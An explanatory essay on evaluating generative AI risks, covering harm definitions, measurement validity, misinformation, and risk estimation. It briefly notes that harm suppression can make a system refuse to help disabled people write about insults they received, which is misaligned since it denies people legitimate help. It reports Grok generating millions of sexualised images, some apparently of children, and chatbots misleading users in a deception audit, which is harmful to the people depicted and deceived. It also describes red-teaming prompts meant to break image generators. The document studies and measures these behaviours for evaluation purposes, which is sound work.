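# Measuring the risks of generative AI: defining risk, choosing evaluation methods and testing images, audio and video

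## What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation of a generative AI system measures how much the system harms, or could harm, people and what they value. Generative systems produce new text, pictures, sound or video, whereas many earlier AI systems only analysed existing data. Developers use evaluation results while building a system and when deciding whether to release it. Policymakers, regulators and civil society groups also want the results, because harm from a widely used system is a matter of public safety.

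Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a framework for safety evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They called it "sociotechnical" because it treats a technology and the people around it as one system. Their main claim is that testing a model alone cannot establish that it is safe.

### What the systems take in and put out

A modality is a kind of content: text, image, audio or video. A multimodal model accepts or produces more than one modality, and what it accepts may differ from what it produces. Three systems from autumn 2026 illustrate the range.

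OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the image system ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, the software developer Willison (2026) gave it a line chart and a typed instruction to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The system returned the chart with a cartoon raccoon, in glasses and a lab coat, in the foreground. People can also upload photographs, and according to Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster*, the system keeps the distinctive details of a reference picture while it changes a single element. A person in a photograph therefore stays recognisable after the edit, so people can use the system to make forgeries as well as birthday cards.

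OpenAI's voice system GPT-Live-1.1 takes in speech and answers in speech. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports in *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026) that subscribers to two paid ChatGPT plans have had it since 15 October and outside developers since 20 November. The earlier GPT-Live-1 could already listen and speak at the same time and pass harder reasoning to other models, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

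The business reporter 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI更新语音模型，C端交互体验向谷歌、豆包看齐*, described OpenAI's first voice mode as a chain of three programs: one turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a synthesiser read the reply aloud. The conversion to text lost tone, emotion and background noise, and the system could not laugh or sing. But a tester could see nearly everything the language model had contributed by reading its written reply. In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the chain with GPT-4o, a single model that turns sound directly into sound, which leaves no intermediate text for a tester to read.

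The Chinese laboratory Sand.ai released MAGI-2, a video generator, on 24 November. A user can supply up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips in one request, according to *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026). The system returns up to 30 seconds of high-definition video, generating the dialogue, sound effects and music in the same pass as the pictures. At 25 frames a second, somebody may have to check 750 still images and a soundtrack for a single clip.

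A safety evaluation can test a bare model or the system that the public uses. Weidinger and colleagues use "system" to mean a trained model together with any further training that adapts it and any filters that block particular inputs or outputs. A filter can block a picture that the model alone would readily produce, so a result for the model may not hold for the system, or vice versa.

### Harm and risk

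A harm is damage to people or to what they value. A risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

One case in the framework's catalogue of harms shows the difference between a harm and a risk. An AI-generated image spread widely on Twitter, several news outlets relied on it to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market dropped briefly. The false beliefs and any trading losses were harms. The risk that a new image generator will cause a similar episode depends on how often people would try to make such a picture, how often the result would pass for real, and how much damage would follow if it did. A grave harm that almost never occurs can therefore be a smaller risk than a mild one that occurs every day.

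Weidinger and colleagues call a risk "established" when people have observed instances of the harm, and "emerging" when they anticipate it from what systems can foreseeably do. Their 2023 catalogue marks each example as real or hypothetical. At that time, scammers imitating a trusted person's voice counted as real, while a system explaining how to create a new biological hazard counted as hypothetical. Assessing an emerging risk depends more on evaluation because there are no past cases to count.

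### The four steps of a directed evaluation

Evaluations are broadly either exploratory or directed. In an exploratory evaluation, testers probe a system without a fixed script, or researchers watch how people actually use it, which is often not how the designers intended. Evaluators find harms this way that nobody had thought to list. A directed evaluation tests for a specific harm, often one that exploration has suggested. For example, if a tester notices that a voice system gives curter replies to speakers of one dialect, a colleague can design a test to find out how often that happens and to whom.

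A directed evaluation has four steps. The evaluator selects a target, operationalises it (defines a procedure for measuring it), takes the measurement, and judges the result against a standard.

Unfair representation in an image generator is a broad concept that can't be observed directly, so an evaluator needs something countable. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a generator that produces more female-looking people when the prompt contains the word "nurse". To measure this, the evaluator might request 500 pictures of a nurse and have people record the apparent gender of each figure. If 480 look female, the measured rate is 96%, but that figure alone does not show whether anything is wrong.

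To judge the proportion of nurses that the generator depicts as women, the evaluator needs a standard, and the same proportion can lead to different judgments depending on which standard is used. If the standard is the country's actual workforce, and 90% of its nurses are women, the generator slightly exaggerates a real pattern. It is much further from an even split. A developer might care only whether the proportion has fallen since the previous version.

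Weidinger and colleagues conclude from this kind of case that evaluation is never neutral, and they find value judgements in the earlier steps as well. For example, evaluators who measure unfair representation by gender and occupation have decided, perhaps without noticing, to leave out age, religion and disability. The right standard also varies with the use. In their example, the same rate of factual errors may be tolerable in a creative writing tool but unacceptable in a news service, where readers take what they see as true. Evaluators can run the same test on both applications but need a different threshold for each.

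### Three layers of evaluation

The claim that a model cannot be shown safe by itself comes from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings, engineers used to assess how each component of a process could fail and treat the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. Weidinger and colleagues, drawing on the work of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, argue that this approach fails where software and people interact with a lot of freedom. Accidents can then arise from the way the parts combine, even when every part works as intended. The approach that studies how the parts combine is called "system safety".

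Whether a generative AI capability causes harm depends on who uses it, for what purpose and in what surroundings. The same realistic picture of an explosion can be a film prop in one setting and a false news report in another, and an evaluator cannot tell which from the picture alone. The framework therefore divides evaluation into three layers, each of which covers more context than the last.

The capability layer covers the system alone, including its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers how people use the system and how it affects them. The systemic impact layer covers society, the economy and the natural environment. In the Pentagon case, a capability test would check whether a generator can produce a convincing picture of an explosion at a named building. A human interaction study would show the picture to people, with and without a label marking it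 as synthetic, and record how many believed it. Research on systemic impact would examine whether newsrooms check such pictures before publishing them, and how much people trust genuine photographs once fakes become common.

Some effects are visible at only one layer. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of creative work becoming more alike as many people rely on the same few systems, which no test of a single conversation could detect. Other effects, such as environmental damage, appear at several layers. Evaluators can record a system's energy use per request as an early indicator, but the actual damage depends on the local grid and on where a data centre draws its cooling water.

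Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, and some of the work can begin before a system exists, for instance by studying the economic effects of a comparable older technology. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) point out in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that different groups are suited to different parts of the work. Model developers are best placed to examine capabilities, companies that build applications can see how their users behave, and governments and other outside bodies are better suited to studying society at large.

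Although harm depends on context, a capability test can sometimes rule out a harm on its own. If a voice system cannot imitate a real person, nobody can use it to impersonate someone's daughter on the telephone, and no study of telephone users is needed to establish that. Showing that a system cannot do something is hard, however, because the testers may not have found the right prompt. If a test shows that a system can imitate voices, evaluators need to consider context, because the system could be used to impersonate people or to help those who have lost their own voices.

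The more serious difficulty is that the possible contexts of use are unlimited. Developers promote many of these systems as general-purpose, and before release they do not know who will use them or for what. Weidinger and colleagues accept this and suggest that evaluators imagine particular uses in advance, start with the most dangerous, and then monitor what happens after release. This is sensible, but any verdict before release still rests partly on guesses about use.

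### Six areas of harm

Weidinger and colleagues also merged earlier lists of harms, several of which dealt with one modality only, into a single catalogue with six areas:

- Representation and toxicity harms occur when a system misrepresents or leaves out certain groups, or generates hateful or abusive content, as when an image generator draws only Christian churches in response to "a house of worship".
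- Misinformation harms occur when a system generates inaccurate or misleading material, or helps it spread, and people come to hold false beliefs as a result.
- Information and safety harms occur when a system leaks, generates or correctly infers private or hazardous information, such as a private photograph from its training data.
- Malicious use covers cases in which a system makes it cheaper or easier for someone to do deliberate damage, for example through fraud, fake news sites or weapons.
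- Human autonomy and integrity harms occur when a system undermines people's control over their own choices or identity, whether by manipulating them, making them dependent on it or reproducing their likeness without consent.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harms occur when the development or use of AI deepens inequality, worsens people's work, weakens creative trades or damages the environment.

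The areas overlap. A fake recording of a politician may be misinformation, malicious use and a violation of that politician's integrity at once, and what an evaluator counts depends on which of these they test for. A test for misinformation would count the listeners who believed the recording, while a test for violation of integrity would count the recording as a harm even if every listener knew it was fake.

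### Tests made for text, systems that do more

None of the six areas is specific to one modality, but researchers built most existing safety tests for text, the output of the chatbots that spread first and fastest. Generative AI systems now also produce pictures, speech and video, where the same harm can take a different form.

A picture has to show specific details where a written reply could hedge or mention several possibilities. A generated picture of a wedding shows particular clothes, a particular building and people of a particular appearance, even if the request specified none of them, and each of those choices can carry a stereotype. Violent and sexual material is also more shocking to see than to read about. Sound brings risks that have no real counterpart in writing. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for its first model to handle speech directly, lists the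 unauthorised generation of voices and the identification of speakers among the main risks. A test that examines only the words will miss a cloned voice if the words are innocent.

Developers have added some tests beyond text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document from October, has sections on vision, hallucinations, health and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). But vision concerns the images a model receives, so a developer can test it thoroughly and still learn nothing about the images, voices or videos a system generates.

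Compositional harms, which arise from combining modalities when each part is harmless alone, are even harder to evaluate. Weidinger and Isaac observe that a description of an animal is harmless until someone applies it to a picture of a person. Similarly, ordinary footage of a military exercise becomes misinformation when the soundtrack describes an invasion. If the invasion is real and the narration accurate, neither a checker who reads only the transcript nor one who watches only the silent footage would find a false statement.

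## Turning a named harm into something that can be counted

Suppose two people review a video that pairs footage of a military exercise with accurate commentary on a real invasion. One counts it as misinformation because viewers will think they are watching the invasion, while the other does not because nothing said in it is false. They disagree about what "misinformation" covers, so watching the video again will not settle the question. Without a written definition, the number of videos counted as misinformation will depend on who is counting.

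Social scientists have long had to measure ideas such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI poses the same kind of problem, and they borrow an approach to it from political science.

### Four levels, from an idea to a number

Adcock and Collier (2001) set out the scheme in *Measurement Validity* for political scientists studying subjects such as democracy. Wallach and colleagues adapt it to AI systems and keep its four levels.

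The background concept is everything that people associate with a word such as "demeaning", including conflicting meanings. The systematised concept is one explicit definition drawn from those meanings, which specifies what observable things count as instances. Measurement instruments are the procedures that produce the measurements, which are numbers. These procedures include annotation guidelines, classifiers (programs that sort outputs into categories), scoring rules and methods of combining scores.

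Four processes link the levels. Systematisation turns the background concept into a definition, and operationalisation turns the definition into instruments. Application runs the instruments on a set of outputs. Interrogation checks whether the resulting numbers mean what people take them to mean, for which Wallach and colleagues offer seven "lenses" of validity. Evaluators often return to earlier steps. If annotators in a pilot study keep disagreeing, the evaluator may have to rewrite the definition as well as the guidelines.

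The main benefit is that arguments about what a harm means stay separate from arguments about how to measure it. Suppose a test finds that 2% of a chatbot's replies demean somebody, and a critic thinks the figure is too low. The definition may leave out remarks that the critic considers demeaning, or the annotators may have missed some cases. Training the annotators better would help with missed cases but not with a definition that is too narrow.

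AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both start from broad definitions and left crowdworkers to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and the scores don't show how they decided.

### Demeaning text, worked through

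Wallach and colleagues illustrate the process with text that demeans social groups. The evaluator first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The evaluator then picks a definition, such as text that makes dehumanising or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This definition is still too loose for counting, because two readers can disagree about what is offensive.

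The next step is to find observable features of language that make a text demeaning. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) lists such features. Speech act theory treats an utterance as an action with a purpose and effects. The purpose of "Can you pass the salt?" is to make a request, and its effect may be that somebody passes the salt. Applied to a chatbot, the theory separates what the text does from what happens in the world as a result. Corvi and colleagues class the harm, which is the reinforcement of a social hierarchy, as an effect. Annotators count the demeaning acts, which they can identify by reading the text.

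Their taxonomy groups 20 patterns of demeaning language into four families. A text can stigmatise a group (by using a slur or associating the group with disease), treat it as alien, reduce it to a few features, or dehumanise it. Flattery, such as praising a group for being so brave, counts as reducing it to a few features. Dehumanising a group includes comparing its members to animals and advocating that others treat them like animals or children.

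Wallach and colleagues then define an indicator for each pattern they choose. An indicator is a variable that records one observable property, here the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. If *x*ᵢⱼ is that count for pattern *j* in output *i*, the output's score is the sum over all patterns, *s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ, and the total for a set of outputs is Σᵢ *s*ᵢ.

For example, suppose a chatbot writes three replies. One compares older people to cattle and calls them a disease, one contains nothing demeaning, and one describes women as furniture. The scores are 2, 0 and 1, and the total is 3. The violation rate, the share of outputs that meet the definition, is two out of three. A chatbot that rarely demeans anyone but does so at great length may have a high total and a low violation rate. Simple addition gives a call to cage people the same weight as a remark that they whine. An evaluator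 who objects can assign weights, but should do so in the definition, where others can see them.

Once the definition is complete, the evaluator needs people to read the replies and identify the patterns in them. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. All of these readers need guidelines with examples and counterexamples of each pattern, and the evaluator needs to run a pilot study to find out where the guidelines are ambiguous.

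The evaluator also needs replies to read, and the choice of replies determines what the resulting number measures. Replies to ordinary users can show how often a typical person will see demeaning text. Replies to people trying to provoke the system are more useful to a developer building safeguards, but they cannot show what typical users will see. An unreleased system has no ordinary users yet. Replaying messages that people sent to an older chatbot does not solve this, because what people type depends on what the chatbot has just told them. Some researchers simulate users instead, which Wallach and colleagues accept only with careful validation.

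All this takes a lot of work, which is partly why evaluators skip the definition. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether a language model could draft one. For each of two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, a domain expert scored two AI-written definitions and one from published research on a scale from 1 to 5. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 for clarity. For connection to observable things, the published definition scored 1 and both AI drafts scored 2. On digital empathy, an AI draft from a single prompt scored 4 on both measures, while the published definition scored 2 on both.

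These scores don't establish that AI writes better definitions than people do, because only one expert judged each concept, both experts were co-authors, and the team had condensed the published definitions from prose into its own template. But the low marks suggest that even a carefully written definition can leave a lot for annotators to decide.

### The same concept in pictures

Corvi and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for language only and expect it to need some adaptation for other modalities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how far an image generator demeans women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The table lists some of the text indicators and what an annotator could look for in a picture for each one.

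| Indicator for text | What a picture can show | Use for images |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing people to animals or objects | A person with animal features, or posed as furniture | Keep, with visual examples in the guidelines |
| Reducing people to their bodies | A figure cropped to a body part | Keep |
| Associating a group with dirt or disease | Filthy rooms, visible sores | Keep, but compare with pictures of other groups |
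| Slurs | Legible lettering, or a well-known hostile caricature | Replace with a list of caricatures |
| Advocating or threatening mistreatment | Mistreatment taking place, but no recommendation | Replace with signs of approval, such as a cheering crowd |
| Denying that somebody truly belongs to a group | No clear equivalent | Drop |

The biggest change is that a single picture may not express a generalisation. The sentence "Older people are dirty" demeans a whole group, but a picture of one older man in a dirty room may say nothing about older people in general. To find out whether the generator associates age with squalor, the evaluator has to compare rates across two sets of pictures instead of summing occurrences. If 60 of 200 pictures of "an older person at home" show squalor, against 20 of 200 pictures of "a person at home", the rates are 30% and 10%, and the difference of 20 percentage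 points is the evidence of an association.

Annotators also need to know who a picture shows. A demeaning sentence usually names its target, but someone looking at a picture must rely on the prompt or guess from appearance. Many disabilities are invisible, so a test that recognises disability only by the wheelchair could miss that a generator draws disabled people only in wheelchairs.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tried the taxonomy on real pictures. University students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India wrote prompts designed to make image generators fail. They submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful picture, and explained some of them in their own words. The researchers sorted those explanations with the help of Corvi's categories. The most frequent demeaning pattern was poverty that nobody had requested. Streets, homes and workplaces looked poor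 and dirty, sometimes even when the prompt suggested high status. Other pictures linked Pakistani men and Kashmiris with violence, or showed an ethnic group from Karnataka in "tribal clothing".

The unrequested poverty resembles the text pattern that associates a group with dirt, but it appears in the scenery, so a picture can show it without including any people. An evaluator who had translated the text patterns one by one, looking for demeaning portrayals of people, could have missed it. "Most frequent" here means most frequent among complaints. The students were looking for failures and commented on only 15.3% of the pairs, with so few comments from Nigeria that the researchers left that country out of this part of the analysis. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary user would get such a picture.

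### Misinformation: false, believed and important

The patterns of demeaning text all count towards one total, but misinformation needs a different structure. Weidinger and colleagues break it into narrower concepts, each closer to something measurable, and use different concepts at each layer of evaluation. To evaluate the system alone, they use factuality, credibility and societal relevance.

Factuality is whether the content is true. For text, evaluators can check statements automatically against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or have annotators record what share of the statements a source supports. These methods work less well when the source is unreliable or accepted knowledge is changing, as it did with Covid-19. Pictures and sound are harder to check than text because there are few large, current collections to compare them with. Automatic scores can measure how well a picture matches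 a written description, but a picture can match the description of an event that never happened.

Credibility is whether people would believe the content, which evaluators often approximate by measuring realism. They ask people to rate how real a picture looks or to tell it from a photograph, or they compute a score such as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how closely generated pictures resemble real ones. Critics have found that FID correlates poorly with what people perceive.

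Weidinger and colleagues use a video of a cat scuba diving to show why factuality is not enough to measure misinformation. The video fails a factuality test because the event never happened, but viewers know that cats don't scuba dive, so they don't form a false belief. Misinformation causes harm through false beliefs and what people do because of them. A test that only counted false content would record the cat video and the faked explosion at the Pentagon as one failure each.

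The cat video also shows a weakness of measuring credibility by realism. It could look as sharp as a nature documentary and get an excellent realism score without persuading anybody. Whether viewers believe it depends on what they already know, whether they trust the person who posted it and where they come across it, and the file contains none of this information.

In the opposite case, someone presents a genuine photograph as evidence for a false claim, which is a common form of visual misinformation. The photograph passes any test of whether it is real, and people believe it. An evaluator can catch this only by scoring the photograph together with its caption.

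Societal relevance is how much it would matter if people believed the content. Just before an election, a fake video of police brutality is likely to do more damage than one of a celebrity eating lunch. No standard measure exists, and what is newsworthy differs from place to place. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that journalists and fact-checkers draw up criteria, such as whether the content concerns law, medicine or news, whether somebody is likely to cite it to support a claim, and whether it provokes fear or anger.

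Adding these scores together, as one adds up demeaning patterns, would be a mistake. The cat video would get the top score for falsehood and perhaps for realism, so it could rank above a blurry but believable picture of a closed polling station. Serious harm requires a misleading claim that people believe and that matters to them. An evaluator could therefore set a threshold for each concept and count only the items that pass all of them.

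At the human interaction layer, evaluators can observe belief directly, and Weidinger and colleagues replace credibility with deception and persuasion. To study deception, evaluators show people real and generated items and record which ones they take to be genuine or true. Persuasion studies measure whether people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour change. The results can differ because someone may believe a fake video of a politician is real and still vote the same way.

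Studies at this layer must also include true material. If a study recorded only how many fakes people believed, a warning that made them distrust everything would look like a complete success. People who have seen many fakes may start to reject genuine evidence. Labelling some items as fake can also make the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, which psychologists call the "implied truth effect".

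At the systemic layer, the evaluator studies whole populations. Possible measures include public trust in the news media and the share of false synthetic content in what people read and watch. Researchers compared activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with more and less access to a chatbot, to see whether people were contributing less to the public web. These measurements are possible only after a system is released and enough people use it. Even then, trust in the media can fall for many reasons unrelated to AI.

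### Declaring the measurement before reading the score

A developer that publishes a compliance rate of 90% for its chatbot has made dozens of choices to arrive at that number. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026), in *ASSERT*, describe a software pipeline from Microsoft that ties each score to a written record of those choices. A language model drafts the definition and the test cases, and people edit them before the test runs. To interpret the result, a reader needs four declarations. In an audit of whether chatbots deceive people, they were as follows:

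- The concept was material misrepresentation: the chatbot leads the user to rely on something that the documents and facts supplied for the test contradict or do not support.
- The instance type, meaning the unit that receives a score, was a whole conversation.
- The population, meaning all the instances that the score is supposed to describe, was the set of conversations that this particular test design could produce.
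- The estimand, meaning the quantity that the score estimates, was the expected share of those conversations that comply with the rules.

Let *c*(*T*) be 1 if conversation *T* complies and 0 if it does not. The estimand is the expected value of *c*(*T*) over the population, and the reported rate is the average of *c*(*T*) over the conversations tested. Testing more conversations brings the reported rate closer to the estimand. To draw conclusions about what the public experiences, the evaluator would need a separate argument that the test conversations resemble real ones, because the population does not include the public's conversations.

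The record also includes definitions the team rejected. The team chose not to limit deception to deliberate lies, because nobody can determine a chatbot's intentions from a transcript. It also rejected counting only plainly false statements, because that would miss misleading omissions and invented sources.

Fogliato and colleagues then tested how much the score depended on the remaining choices. They wrote five scenarios for each combination of six kinds of deceptive behaviour and four situations, such as a user stating a false premise, for a total of 120. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with xAI's Grok 4.3 playing the user for six turns. A model judge, an AI model that scores another system's output against written criteria, checked each conversation for the six forbidden behaviours and four required ones, such as admitting uncertainty. When GPT-5.5 judged its own conversations, 82% complied,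 a violation rate of 18%.

Repeating the judging five times produced rates between 81% and 83%, and repeating the conversations produced rates between 82% and 87%. The researchers treated shifts of that size as noise. Replacing Grok with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user raised the rate above 90%. Changing only the amount of evidence required to flag a conversation moved the rate from about 80% to over 90%. For the same conversations, the rate was 80% with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as the judge and 95% with Grok.

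Judges with similar totals can also disagree a lot about which conversations to flag. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 differed by only two points as judges. They both flagged 10 of the 120 conversations but disagreed about another 26. Opus more often flagged cases where the chatbot gave way a little under pressure, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal errors of fact.

The choice of judge even changed which system looked best. The table gives the percentage of compliant conversations for three systems. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

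| Judge | GPT-5.5 tested | Opus 4.7 tested | Grok 4.3 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first, second or last depending on the judge. A company could have published any one of these rows and given a reasonable explanation of its method.

A conversation fails if it violates any applicable criterion, so each extra criterion adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags each criterion 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a conversation that violates none of its ten applicable criteria still has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, chance of failing. Splitting the rules into more criteria can therefore make a system look worse when its behaviour has not changed.

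Some measurements are more stable than this. When the team tested whether a chatbot guesses users' sensitive attributes, none of the alternatives moved the overall rate by more than about six points. But for a chatbot's responses to people in crisis, the rate differed by more than 30 points between worst-case prompting and a naturalistic mixture. The experiments are small and cover only text. They also held each definition fixed, so they leave out any further shift that changing the definition of deception could cause. I still think they are good evidence that a gap of five or ten points between two systems means little until somebody has tried another judge.

 

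The same four declarations apply to pictures. In the comparison of older people's homes with other homes, the concept is unrequested squalor, the instance type is a single picture, the population is the pictures that a stated set of prompts would produce, and the estimand is the difference between the two groups' rates of squalor. If the prompts come from hostile testers, the result applies to hostile testing, no matter how many pictures the annotators examine.

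### Who decides what counts

Choosing to test for text that demeans women, people over 40 and people with disabilities prioritises those groups over others, and every evaluation involves value judgements like this. The people who label the data also bring their own values, and according to Weidinger and colleagues they tend to be young, female, educated and white. A precise definition doesn't remove these judgements and may hide them, because the resulting number looks like a technical fact. Wallach and colleagues warn that if a developer uses such measurements to suppress demeaning text, a system may refuse to help disabled people write about insults they have received.

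Wallach and colleagues accept that every definition keeps some meanings and discards others, but they argue that separating the definition from the instruments lets more people object. If a trained classifier is the only record of what counts as demeaning, a critic needs technical skills to find out what it covers, whereas anyone can read a list of patterns. In their example, people with disabilities might point out that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational". The evaluator can then add an indicator for it.

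Adcock and Collier point out that a word's established meanings still limit how it can plausibly be defined, and that researchers who stray outside them risk being dismissed or misunderstood. Within those limits, they advise researchers to defend their choice by the purpose of the study rather than insist on what a concept "really" means.

The students in the image project showed that outsiders can raise complaints that the standard categories of harm don't cover. Students in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, which people there frown upon. Students in Karnataka objected when a prompt about children greeting their elders with respect produced a handshake, because they expected the child to touch the elder's feet.

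They also objected to a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, which other people might find harmless or even touching. An evaluator who counts this as a harm marks a generator down for drawing what the user requested, but one who doesn't overrules the people whose norms the project set out to record. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond to such cases.

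A written definition makes this kind of disagreement easier to see, but somebody still has to settle it. Weidinger and colleagues want the thresholds for acceptable performance to be set legitimately, for example by democratic institutions or through deliberations that centre on the people affected. Without such an arrangement, a student in Cape Coast can read a developer's definition and object to it, but the developer can ignore the objection.

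## From a measured rate to an estimate of risk

A violation rate alone can't show how much harm a system does, even when everyone accepts the definition of the harm. Suppose a test finds that 1% of an image generator's outputs meet that definition. If people make 1,000 pictures a day with the generator, about ten will be violations. If they make 10 million, about 100,000 will be. Some of those pictures will never leave the user's computer, while others may reach a newspaper or a victim's employer.

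### Four terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who write safety standards, also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to a hazard, whether an event that can cause harm takes place, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. For a generative AI system, an evaluator can write these elements as a product:

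expected harm = exposure × violation rate × chance that a violation causes harm × severity

The table applies the formula to fraud with cloned voices.

| Term | Meaning for voice fraud | Possible source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Voice clips that people generate each day | The operator's usage records |
| Violation rate | Share of clips that imitate a real person without permission | A laboratory test, if its requests resemble real ones |
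| Chance of harm | Share of those imitations that lead somebody to pay | Studies of listeners, reports from banks and police |
| Severity | Average loss when somebody pays | Victims' reports, bank records |

With invented figures of 1 million clips a day, a violation rate of 0.1%, a 1% chance that an imitation leads to a payment and an average loss of $2,000 per payment, the expected daily harm is 1,000 imitations, leading to ten payments and $20,000 in losses. Halving any of the four figures halves the expected loss. A bank that delays unusual transfers could prevent half of the payments without changing the violation rate.

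A laboratory test can measure the model's violation rate, but only for the requests the testers chose. A study with human participants can give some idea of the chance of harm, although people who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than someone answering the phone at work. Exposure remains unknown until people start using the system.

Expected harm is also an average. Ten $2,000 frauds a day and one $7.3 million fraud a year have the same expected cost, but a company or regulator may well regard the second as worse. Someone deciding whether to release a system may therefore want to know both the expected loss and the probability that losses exceed some amount.

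### What a clean test can rule out

For the most serious harms, developers hope to find no violations. But finding none in 1,000 outputs does not show that the rate is zero, because a rare failure may not have come up.

Let *p* be the true violation rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

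For 1,000 trials with no violations, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of tests of this size would have found a violation. At 10 million outputs a day, a rate of 0.3% means 30,000 harmful outputs a day. The actual number could be far lower, or zero, but this test can't rule out a rate of 0.3%. A single violation in the 1,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.47%, or 47,000 harmful outputs a day.

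The evaluator needs 300,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 100 harmful outputs a day. If the system makes 30-second videos, watching them all once takes 2,500 hours. A bound of one harmful output a day requires 30 million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs ten prompts 100 times each has 1,000 outputs. But if the prompt alone determines whether the system fails, the test amounts to ten trials, and the upper bound is about 26%.

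Even a large test with independent trials doesn't measure how a system responds to requests unlike the ones in the test. Suppose one real request in 1,000 asks a voice system to imitate a politician, and the system complies with half of them. The violation rate in real use is 0.05%, or 5,000 violations a day at 10 million outputs. If the testers never thought of politicians, they will find no violations however long they continue. Their upper bound of 0.3% is correct only because few people make such requests. If a joke spreads online and the share rises to one request in 50, the rate becomes 1% and the system produces 100,000 violations a day, although nobody has changed the model.

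For the same reason, a 20% failure rate on prompts that experts designed to break a system does not mean 2 million failures a day. The evaluator would also need to know what share of real requests resemble those prompts, and how often users try again after a refusal.

### Grok: counting violations in real use

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had a surge in one kind of request. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's public account there to alter pictures. In late December 2025 they began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, which is about a fourteenfold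 rise in exposure.

Because the images were public, researchers could measure violations in real use instead of predicting them from a test. The most widely cited estimate comes from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced from 29 December to 8 January, and used an AI classifier to find photorealistic sexualised pictures of people.

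The classifier flagged 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample. Applying that rate to the whole set gives an estimate of about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The researchers also checked ages by eye and identified 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which gives an estimate of 23,338 across the whole set.

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the larger figure. A rate of 65% in a random sample of 20,000 images has a 95% margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way in the total. The estimate for children is based on far fewer cases, so its margin is wider relative to its size, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

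Classifier mistakes could matter more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. This score combines false alarms and missed images but doesn't show which was more common. If 8% of the flagged images were false alarms and the classifier missed 2% of the sexualised ones, the true total would be about 2.8 million. If the percentages were reversed, it would be about 3.2 million.

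The definition affects the estimate even more. The organisation counted pictures showing people in sexual positions or situations, sexual fluids, or people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach photograph could count. For a separate estimate in the *New York Times*, Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. From 525,000 images posted in the first week of January, they estimated that at least 1.8 million (41%) of the 4.4 million images were sexualised images of women.

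The gap between 41% and 65% is about 35 times the sampling error in the larger figure. The *Times* left out men and children, covered slightly different dates and aimed for a conservative estimate, so the two results don't contradict each other. Both suggest that sexualised images were more than a marginal use of Grok.

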